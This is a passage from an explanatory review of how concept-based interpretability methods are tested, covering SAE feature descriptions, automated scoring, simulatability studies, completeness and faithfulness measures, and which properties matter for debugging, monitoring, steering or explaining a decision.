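People recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched fewer than a third of the pictures correctly. This may be because they described different MCD concepts almost as similarly as they described the same one, as the last two columns show. If all five concepts for a class look like "zebra", each is easy to name, but the names don't help people tell them apart. Word vectors are only a rough measure of agreement, because opposites such as "black" and "white" appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors.

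Asking people whether a proposed description is plausible is a weaker test. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two SAE researchers independently rated interpretations of 40 features, and for 92.5% of the features they agreed on whether the interpretation was plausible enough to pass. But both had read the same interpretations, so we don't know whether either would have thought of them alone. A plausible interpretation can also be false.

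### Describe, predict, score

An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually have language models describe them and test the descriptions. Bills and colleagues introduced this approach for neurons in 2023. It has three steps:

1. **Describe.** Collect texts that activate the feature and ask a language model what they have in common.
2. **Predict.** Give a language model the description and some new texts, and ask which of them activate the feature.
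3. **Score.** Compare the predictions with the feature's actual activations.

The result is the automated interpretability score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it for M texts as

score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

where yₘ is 1 if text m activates the feature and 0 if not, ŷₘ is the prediction, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a correct prediction. The paper calls this average precision, but the formula is ordinary accuracy.

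The prediction step has several versions. In "detection", the language model judges whether anything in a text activates the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate it. In "simulation", it predicts how strongly each token activates the feature, which takes much more compute.

People can do the prediction step too. In *C2R* (2026), three people repeated the process for 30 features, and their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. Their feature scores correlated less well with GPT-5-mini's, at 0.74. This can happen when most predictions are easy, because the few disagreements then determine which features rank highest.

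In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features from a system that retrieves medical texts. For 27 of 30 passages, their averaged ratings correctly predicted whether the feature was active, with an AUROC of 0.92. But the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result doesn't show how well descriptions work for typical features.

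### Why a description needs precision and recall

A feature can have a high score and still miss most of the texts that fit its description. If we treat the feature as a detector for what its description names, precision is the share of activating texts that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting texts that activate the feature. A "harmful requests" feature with high precision and low recall activates almost only on harmful requests but misses most of them, so its inactivity is not a reliable sign that a request is safe.

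Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts mention watermelons. A feature described as "watermelon" is active on 45 of these and on 5 other texts, so its precision is 45/50 = 90% and its recall is 45/100 = 45%. We can test the description by using it to predict whether the feature is active on ten random texts that activate it and ten that don't. On average, the prediction is right for nine of the ten activating texts. Only 55 of the 950 inactive texts mention watermelons, so it is right for about 9.4 of the ten inactive ones. The description scores about 92%, although the feature is inactive on more than half of the texts that mention watermelons.

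To measure recall without a description, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated each feature, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

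Most features did well, but 23 of the 1,347 with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 activated on a fifth or fewer of the new texts. A text might fail to activate a feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote a bad example, so annotators compared texts with the feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. Most of the failures were therefore caused by the features rather than by bad examples.

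Larger SAEs had lower recall. Average recall on Gemma-2-2B was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which, for example, a "math" feature stops activating on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature covers it. The true averages may be lower, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that need a long context, which together made up to 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

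Image models may have a similar problem. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) created pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching feature changed. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse.

### The coffee feature and the coffin

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked individual descriptions of features from public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B by hand. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the descriptions, and several were misleading.

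| Described as | What they found |
|---|---|
| Coffee | Also active on "coffin" |
| Morocco | Also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also active on exposure in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself |
| Climate change | Active on over 96% of all tokens |

The first feature affected the output in the same way. Given a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, Llama continued with "coffin". When the researchers steered against the feature, the model wrote "casket" instead. The feature apparently represents the letters "coff" rather than the drink.

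Ronge and colleagues argue that such cases undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. But people can understand "words containing 'coff'", so this feature is interpretable even though its description is wrong. It is still much less useful than the description suggests, because it won't explain how the model handles coffee as a topic.

Descriptions can also fail to distinguish between features. One layer had five features whose descriptions mentioned coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fit each description, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and measured which of the five features was most active on each set of terms. The intended feature was most active for only two of the five sets, while guessing would get one right on average.

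These examples don't show how common bad descriptions are, because the researchers picked the features by hand. They also found features that matched their descriptions well, including one for regret and sadness and one for phrases like "would have". But the examples do show a weakness in the scoring. Ordinary text rarely mentions coffins, so a test on random texts would seldom include them. As with the first-letter features earlier, the test should include near misses.

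### Readable features in random networks

Like probes, automated scores need an untrained network as a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored the features' descriptions by fuzzing.

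For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped, but random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model random numbers in place of each word's usual representation, with new numbers every time the word appeared. Scores were then close to chance.

The control suggests that a random network can have readable features because its weights still turn the same word into related activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "coffee". The description "the word coffee" then predicts that feature almost perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing about coffee.

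Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy suggests an abstract feature only if the feature's description also predicts its activations well, because the control with random inputs had high entropy too.

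These results don't show that SAE features from trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that. A feature such as "the word coffee" may really be readable in a random network, so a high average score isn't by itself evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. A researcher who wants to claim that should run the same scoring on a random copy of the model and examine what kinds of features account for the difference.

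### Predicting the model from its concepts

The most demanding test measures simulatability, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

Participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked which were present. The website used their answers to calculate a score for each of four scene classes, and participants then guessed which class the network had predicted. Another group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts. In the table, "concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in a photograph that participants marked as present.

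| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's prediction identified | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would identify the prediction 25% of the time, so all four explanations may have helped. But the concepts were barely better than the examples and took longer to use.

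For the concept groups, the table shows the accuracy of the class with the highest calculated score, not the participants' own guesses. The study used only photographs for which perfect answers about the concepts would have led to the network's prediction, so all the errors came from people misjudging which concepts were present. The figures give little evidence about whether people could have combined the concepts themselves.

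Participants then saw what share of the network's predictions could be explained with each number of concepts, and chose how many they would want in an explanation. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32, whereas existing methods used hundreds or even more than a thousand.

The exact limit is based mostly on these preferences. Nobody had to work with 64 concepts, and accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32, although people took more than twice as long with 32. The limit is sensible for an explanation that someone has to check by hand, but a researcher can still study thousands of concepts and show a reader only the few that matter for a particular case.

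An explanation may not help people predict a model's output even if it uses only a few concepts. In the zebra study by Schrouff and colleagues, only scores for the individual picture helped.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Human studies are too expensive for comparing many methods, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced the participants with language models. The models to be explained were text classifiers, including one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. Each test has three phases:

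1. The language model, called the simulator, reads a description of the task and sometimes a list of the most important concepts for each class.
2. It reads example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes along with the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the classifier's output on new texts. It gets no explanations for these, because they could give away the answer.

The simulatability score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's output, whether or not the classifier was right.

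Non-negative factorisation, the method behind CRAFT, ranked first with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. SAEs tied for second with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Principal component analysis and a closely related method ranked below giving no explanation. Rankings were similar with two Gemini models.

The simulators might not have needed the explanations, though. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the real class names, explanations made no clear difference to its score. The explanations helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". According to the paper, nobody has shown that people would rank the methods in the same order.

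Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, reproduced the broad ranking and looked more closely at this problem. Half of their test texts were ones that the classifier got right and half were ones that it got wrong. A simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the true answer would therefore score 0.5. Yet simulators that saw only the task description and class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to share at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

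0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Some texts may simply mislead both models. A high score therefore doesn't show that the simulator learned anything from an explanation.

Changing the explanation often made little difference to the score. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation treated words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the "dentist" class, while another's treated "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. Both methods scored 0.712 on average. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator couldn't easily solve the task without them.

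Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. The researchers added a baseline that used the class names as concepts, so its explanation for "Class_0" was "surgeon". This gives no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method because it showed the simulator what the hidden label meant. Real explanations can do the same less obviously, since "scalpel" and "operation" also reveal the label. Telling the simulator what all the labels mean would remove this advantage but also let the simulator solve the task directly again.

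Poché and colleagues recommend several controls:

- Include many texts that the classifier gets wrong, since these separate simulating the classifier from solving the task.
- Include a baseline that reveals the class names, and don't trust a ranking that it wins.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
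- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't already solve.

It would also help to report the simulator's accuracy separately on inputs the classifier gets wrong, because an explanation that only helps the simulator solve the task wouldn't help it predict the classifier's mistakes. The simulators in the 2026 study had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. Larger models would also be better at solving the task directly, which makes the controls more important.

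People can take the same shortcut, since participants in the zebra study were right about most pictures without seeing any explanation. Human studies therefore also need a comparison group that sees no explanations and many cases where the model is wrong.

### Concepts people do not have yet

Most of these tests favour concepts that people already know. A network may use a concept that nobody has named, and a language model asked to describe it will probably choose the nearest familiar word. Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a short description. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and tell examples that activate it from examples that don't. The odd-one-out test allows for such features because nobody has to name the concept.

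The best-known attempt to teach people a network's concepts used chess. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. They represented concepts as directions in the network's activations and kept the concepts that another network could learn from example positions and that seemed to go beyond what human games contain.

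Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new positions for the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. The test measured whether the players could find AlphaZero's moves, which is a form of simulatability. Nobody had to name the concepts first. Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. A comparison group that studied strong moves unrelated to the concepts would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of learning the concepts.

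John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people should coin new words for concepts that human and machine vocabularies don't share. A useful word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model and trained only the numbers representing those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied. This shows that a model can learn a word for something people want. Interpretability also requires people to learn words for things the model represents, which is harder, and the demonstration doesn't show that they can.

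Whether to test for familiarity or teachability depends on the reader. Someone who has 20 seconds to check a decision needs familiar concepts, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's "grounding" criterion, which requires immediate understanding, suits that case. Teachability is the better test for researchers and other experts who have time to learn, because requiring familiarity would have ruled out the chess concepts before any grandmaster saw them.

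Tests of teachability need their own control, because people can memorise arbitrary categories given enough examples, much as a powerful probe can. One solution is to adapt the control task from probing by teaching one group the concept and another group an arbitrary grouping of similar examples, using the same number of examples and the same amount of time. Both groups would then sort new examples, including near misses. If the first group does much better, the concept has a pattern that people can learn. To find out whether learning it helps them understand the model, the study would also have to measure whether they get better at predicting the model's outputs, especially its mistakes.

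## Choosing concepts when the tests disagree

Few concepts pass every test, so a researcher often has to decide what to do with a mixed result. The first step is to check whether the tests used the same layer, token position and examples. A probe on a middle layer and an ablation on the final layer can disagree simply because the model has finished using the concept before the final layer.

| Result | Example | What the result still supports | What to do next |
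|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, but removing it doesn't change the output | Phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer | The layer carries information about the concept | Test other layers and tasks, and check whether later layers rebuild the concept |
| Changes the output, but probes barely find it | Object tokens in the middle layers of the counting network | Something at that position affects the answer | Try coarser labels and a small nonlinear probe |
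| High TCAV score, but changing the input has no effect | Colour of the horizontal and vertical bars | A small step along the direction tends to raise the class score | Measure the size of the effect |
| Separable and affects the output, but mixed with another concept | The grass direction that contains stripes | Something in the direction matters | Balance the examples, or edit one concept at a time |
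| Affects the output, but nobody can say what it means | An SAE feature with no visible theme | The feature is a real influence on the output | Try to teach it from examples, and look for several concepts mixed together |
| Easy to understand, but steering with it fails | The feature for words like "primary" | The feature detects a pattern in the text | Use it for detection, and find another feature for steering |
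| Clear description, but the wrong one | The "coffee" feature that is active on "coffin" | The feature responds to something that includes the described cases | Test near misses and rewrite the description |
| Every concept affects the output, but the set recovers little of it | The zebra classifier below | Each concept plays some part | Look for missing concepts, starting with inputs the set gets wrong |
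| The set recovers the output, but the concepts make no sense to people | Random directions | The set keeps the information the model needs | Compare it with a random set of the same size |

### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares human interpretability with steering. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), using five architectures and six levels of sparsity on each. The sparsest SAEs had about 50 active features per token, and the least sparse had about 820.

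Each SAE received an automated interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, the researchers steered the model with 100 of the SAE's features while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

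The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, this checks whether the more interpretable one also has the higher steering score. Without ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs),

so 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite rankings, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For example, suppose three SAEs have interpretability scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and steering scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

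Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. Sparsity may explain part of the link. When the researchers compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average τ fell to 0.17, with an interval that included zero. For SAEs with about 50 active features, τ was 0.54, and for those with about 520 it was −0.22. Each of these groups has only 15 SAEs, though, and the −0.22 could easily be due to chance.

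To select the features that steer best, the researchers then amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and favoured the features with the largest changes. Average steering scores roughly doubled or more, from 0.13 to 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.14 to 0.29 in Gemma-2-9B. The new scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

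An SAE's interpretability did not predict how much it gained from this selection (τ = −0.07, interval −0.20 to 0.07). The researchers conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering features, but they measured the percentage gain instead of the final score. An SAE that improves from 0.05 to 0.15 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 gains only 100% but steers better. The result therefore doesn't show whether more interpretable SAEs end up with better or worse steering features.

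Results about whole SAEs also need not hold for single features, because each SAE's score is an average. In an invented example, SAE A and SAE B have two features each:

| Feature | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

SAE B has the higher average on both measures, so the two rankings of the SAEs agree. Within each SAE, though, the more interpretable feature steers worse, so someone choosing between features in one SAE has to test each feature. Li and colleagues compared 200 individual concepts, which is closer to that situation, and also found only weak correlations between output effects and readability.

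### Accuracy, sparsity and single meanings

Some of these conflicts may be unavoidable. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, studied three goals for an SAE: reconstructing the activations accurately, using few active features per input, and giving each feature a single meaning. They measure mixed meanings by comparing each feature's direction dᵢ with the directions vⱼ of the true concepts:

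P = average over features of (1 − maxⱼ cos²(dᵢ, vⱼ)).

A feature that points along one concept contributes 0, and a feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5.

They proved that a stricter limit on P can never reduce the number of active features needed for a given accuracy, because it rules out some SAEs and the best of those that remain can't be better than the best of them all. The proof holds for any data, but it leaves open whether single meanings require any extra active features.

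A toy model shows when giving each feature a single meaning makes an SAE less accurate. The SAE has only two features for pictures that may contain sand, sea and a dog. Sand and sea appear together in 30% of pictures, sand without sea in 10%, and sea without sand in another 10%. Half of the pictures contain a dog. If each feature has a single meaning, the SAE must leave out one concept, which causes errors in 40% of pictures if that concept is sand or sea, and in 50% if it is the dog. If one feature means "sand and sea" and the other means "dog", errors occur only in the 20% of pictures where sand or sea appears without the other, so the SAE with the mixed feature is more accurate.

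Mixing concepts in one feature can also reduce the number of active features. Even when an SAE has enough features to represent every concept separately, it needs two active features to represent a beach with sand and sea, whereas a single combined feature can represent both.

The error rate depends on how often concepts occur together, which is different from how strongly they are correlated. If sand and sea each appeared independently in 80% of pictures, they would be uncorrelated, but the combined feature would still cause errors in only 32% of pictures, compared with at least 50% for single-meaning features.

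The toy model assumes that concepts are either present or absent, that their directions are perpendicular, that the SAE has no bias terms, and that each feature is a plain sum of true concepts. For single-meaning SAEs, it also assumes that each feature has the same encoder and decoder direction, which Mencattini and colleagues show involves no loss of generality. Real activations may not satisfy the other assumptions, and the researchers present their results as principles, not exact descriptions of real SAEs.

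They conclude that reducing mixed meanings without losing accuracy or sparsity requires different training data, not a better architecture. This follows only if the SAEs are already as good as possible. If existing SAEs are far from that, better training could reduce mixed meanings and improve both accuracy and sparsity.

They also used the trade-off to check measures of interpretability. If one SAE reconstructs activations better than another with fewer active features, they expect its features to have more mixed meanings. But in one set of SAEs trained on Gemma, automated interpretability scores rated that SAE as more interpretable in 89% of such pairs. This is only weak evidence against the scores, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE under each limit, and two real SAEs may not follow the pattern.

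### When the set misses the main cause

Testing concepts one at a time can also produce a poor explanation. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues point out that several concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the main one has not been found.

Suppose a classifier gives 2 points for a horse-like shape and 1 point each for stripes, an upright mane and grassland. It answers "zebra" if the total is at least 3. Each property appears independently in half of the pictures, and the classifier is always right. A researcher tests stripes, manes and grassland, and finds that all three raise the zebra score. Adding or removing any one of them changes the answer for a quarter of pictures, so each matters. But the researcher didn't test the shape, which changes the answer for three quarters of pictures.

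Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score that reveals this problem:

completeness = (best accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

They estimate the best accuracy by training a small network to turn the concepts' values back into activations and then running the rest of the model on the result.

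In the zebra example, the answer is always "zebra" if stripes, mane and grassland are all present, and never "zebra" if all are absent. These cases make up a quarter of the pictures. In the rest, the answer depends entirely on the shape, so someone who knows only the other three properties has to guess. Their best accuracy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, which gives a completeness of (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The shape alone gives an accuracy of 0.875 and a completeness of 0.75.

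Completeness can also rise suddenly. If a model answers "yes" when an odd number of independent properties are present, knowing all but one of them is no better than guessing, so completeness stays at 0 until the last property is added, then jumps to 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit with ConceptSHAP, which averages how much each concept adds to the score over every order in which the concepts could be added. With two such properties, each receives 0.5.

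Adding a concept can never reduce the best possible accuracy, so completeness favours large sets. A set containing every activation in the layer would be perfectly complete but explain nothing. For film reviews, four concepts, two mostly negative and two mostly positive, were enough for a completeness of 0.97. For 50 kinds of animals, Yeh and colleagues began with 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates, which is more than the 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing to people. A practical compromise is to measure completeness for several set sizes, show readers a small set, and tell them how much of the model's accuracy it recovers.

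Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set is complete but its concepts make no sense to people, the model may rely on concepts that are hard to explain. The set could also be complete just because it is large. As their later review notes, even random directions carry some information about the prediction, so a large enough random set could be complete too.

Measuring accuracy against the correct labels causes another problem. Suppose the model and the concept-based predictions are both right 90% of the time but make different mistakes. The completeness is 1, although they disagree on 20% of inputs. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the concepts with the model's outputs instead. They define incompleteness as the smallest error with which any function of the concepts can reproduce those outputs,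 and prove that

incompleteness ≤ output error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The output error comes from rebuilding the activations from the concepts and running the rest of the model on the result. L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the activations.

Accurate reconstruction therefore guarantees a nearly complete set if L is not too large, but a set can be nearly complete without it. On a ResNet-50, the output error was a tenth to a quarter of the upper limit, partly because most reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affected the output. The guarantee doesn't cover human interpretability, which Kůr and colleagues say requires a separate evaluation.

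### Testing the faithfulness of a set

*FACE* shows that methods trained only to reconstruct activations can change the model's predictions. Rebuilding a ResNet-34's activations from CRAFT's concepts reduced accuracy from 100% to 40% on pictures of trains that the model had originally classified correctly. The FACE method adds a penalty for changing the predicted probabilities. On ImageNet, its reconstruction error was 0.50, compared with 0.30 for ICE, an earlier factorisation method, but it kept the predictions closer to the originals.

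They also tested whether the concepts that each method ranked as most important really mattered, in two ways:

- **Concept deletion** removes concepts from the activations in order of importance. The score is the area above the accuracy curve, so it is high if accuracy falls quickly.
- **Concept insertion** starts with blank activations and adds the concepts in the same order. The score is high if accuracy recovers quickly.

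On ImageNet, the deletion scores were 0.89 for FACE, 0.75 for CRAFT and 0.48 for ICE. The insertion scores were much closer, at 0.97, 0.93 and 0.91, because a few concepts were enough to recover the right class with any of the methods. FACE had an advantage because it is trained to preserve predictions, which is close to what both tests measure.

Because deletion has the same weaknesses as other ablations, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. They instead ask how well one can calculate the model's output from the explanation itself, using a simple formula called a surrogate:

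predicted score for a class = sum over concepts of (importance for that class × amount in the input).

They compare the result with the model's output for every class, not just the top-scoring one. They argue that a surrogate should be simple because it stands for the reasoning a reader has to do. If it takes a neural network to get from the concepts to the output, the reader still doesn't know how the model reached its answer.

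They checked their measure, SURF, on explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation used the weights of the model's own final layer, and the worst used random directions and importances. SURF ranked them correctly. A measure based on Yeh and colleagues' completeness score agreed with the model's top class 9% of the time for the perfect explanation and 98% for the random one.

The 9% probably reflects a failure to train the small network, because the final layer's own directions contain everything needed to calculate the output. The 98% is more informative because it shows that random directions can be nearly complete. The check favours SURF, though, since its formula has the same form as the layer it was explaining.

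Kumar and Ahuja then tested existing methods on a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object, using five concepts per class. In the table, the probability error is 0 if the surrogate reproduces all the model's probabilities and 1 if there is no overlap.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.20 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.38 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.43 | 99.4% |
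| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.88 | 6.3% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. For CRAFT, the surrogate usually finds the right class but gets the probabilities badly wrong. This may be partly because CRAFT's importance scores measure how much each concept contributes to variation in the output and weren't designed as weights for a sum. CRAFT's low faithfulness score still matters to a reader who would naturally add up the importance scores, but it doesn't prove that CRAFT found the wrong concepts. SURF also works only on a model's final layer.

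Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and their gains soon levelled off. In the FACE experiments, deletion and insertion scores also improved little beyond 25 concepts. A sensible number of concepts is the number at which the scores level off, provided that people can still use that many.

### Several features for one concept

A set of features can also be larger than necessary because some of them are redundant. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for this redundancy in more than 600 SAEs. They ranked the features in each SAE by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input. They counted two features as near-duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Features in the most dominant quarter typically had 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

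Dominant features were also slightly harder to describe. Given a feature's description, a language model had to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. It ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for dominant features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference wasn't significant for two of the seven architectures. A large activation doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation.

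In one SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Adding either one changed the model's next-token predictions in almost the same way (the two effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94), but the features were rarely active together, so a reader would probably list them as separate concepts. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding.

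Sharding can make an important concept look unimportant. If ten features each carry a tenth of the effect of "colour", all ten may be missing from a list of the top five. Researchers should therefore group features with similar effects on the output and measure each group's importance before ranking features. Zhang and Wang recommend checking dominant features for duplicates and mixed meanings before using an SAE to explain or change a model.

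### What each purpose requires

Someone debugging a classifier needs to know what causes its mistakes, so a concept's effect on the output matters most. Separating the concept from whatever usually accompanies it is almost as important, because a fix aimed at grass will fail if the direction represents stripes. Completeness also helps, because the fault may lie in a concept that nobody thought to test. Familiarity matters least, and a less obvious concept may be more informative. For photographs labelled "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, while FACE's was facial features. If the network relies on facial features, changing only the hair colour should have little effect on its answer.

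When a concept is used to monitor a language model for something like harmful requests, separability on new kinds of text matters most. The monitor can work even if the direction it uses has no effect on the model's answer. But a high AUROC is not enough when the concept is rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, it will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms will be real. The test data should include a realistic share of harmless text, especially harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Recall should be tested separately. The people who review the alarms need to understand the concept well enough to recognise a false one.

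The best feature for steering produces the intended change with few side effects and leaves the text coherent. Selectivity therefore matters more than a clear description, which can help a researcher find candidates but not choose between them.

A person affected by a decision, such as a patient whose scan led to a diagnosis, needs a few familiar concepts and an account of that particular case. A concept's average importance can mislead them about their own case. In the zebra classifier, shape matters most overall. But a picture with only the right shape and stripes has a total of exactly the 3 needed, so removing either one changes the answer. A picture with all four properties has a total of 5, and removing any one leaves at least 3, so no single property is necessary and naming just one as the reason would be wrong.

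Replacing a strange but influential concept with a familiar one that hardly affected the output would make the explanation easier to follow but false. If the familiar concepts account for only part of the output, the explanation given to the patient should make that clear.
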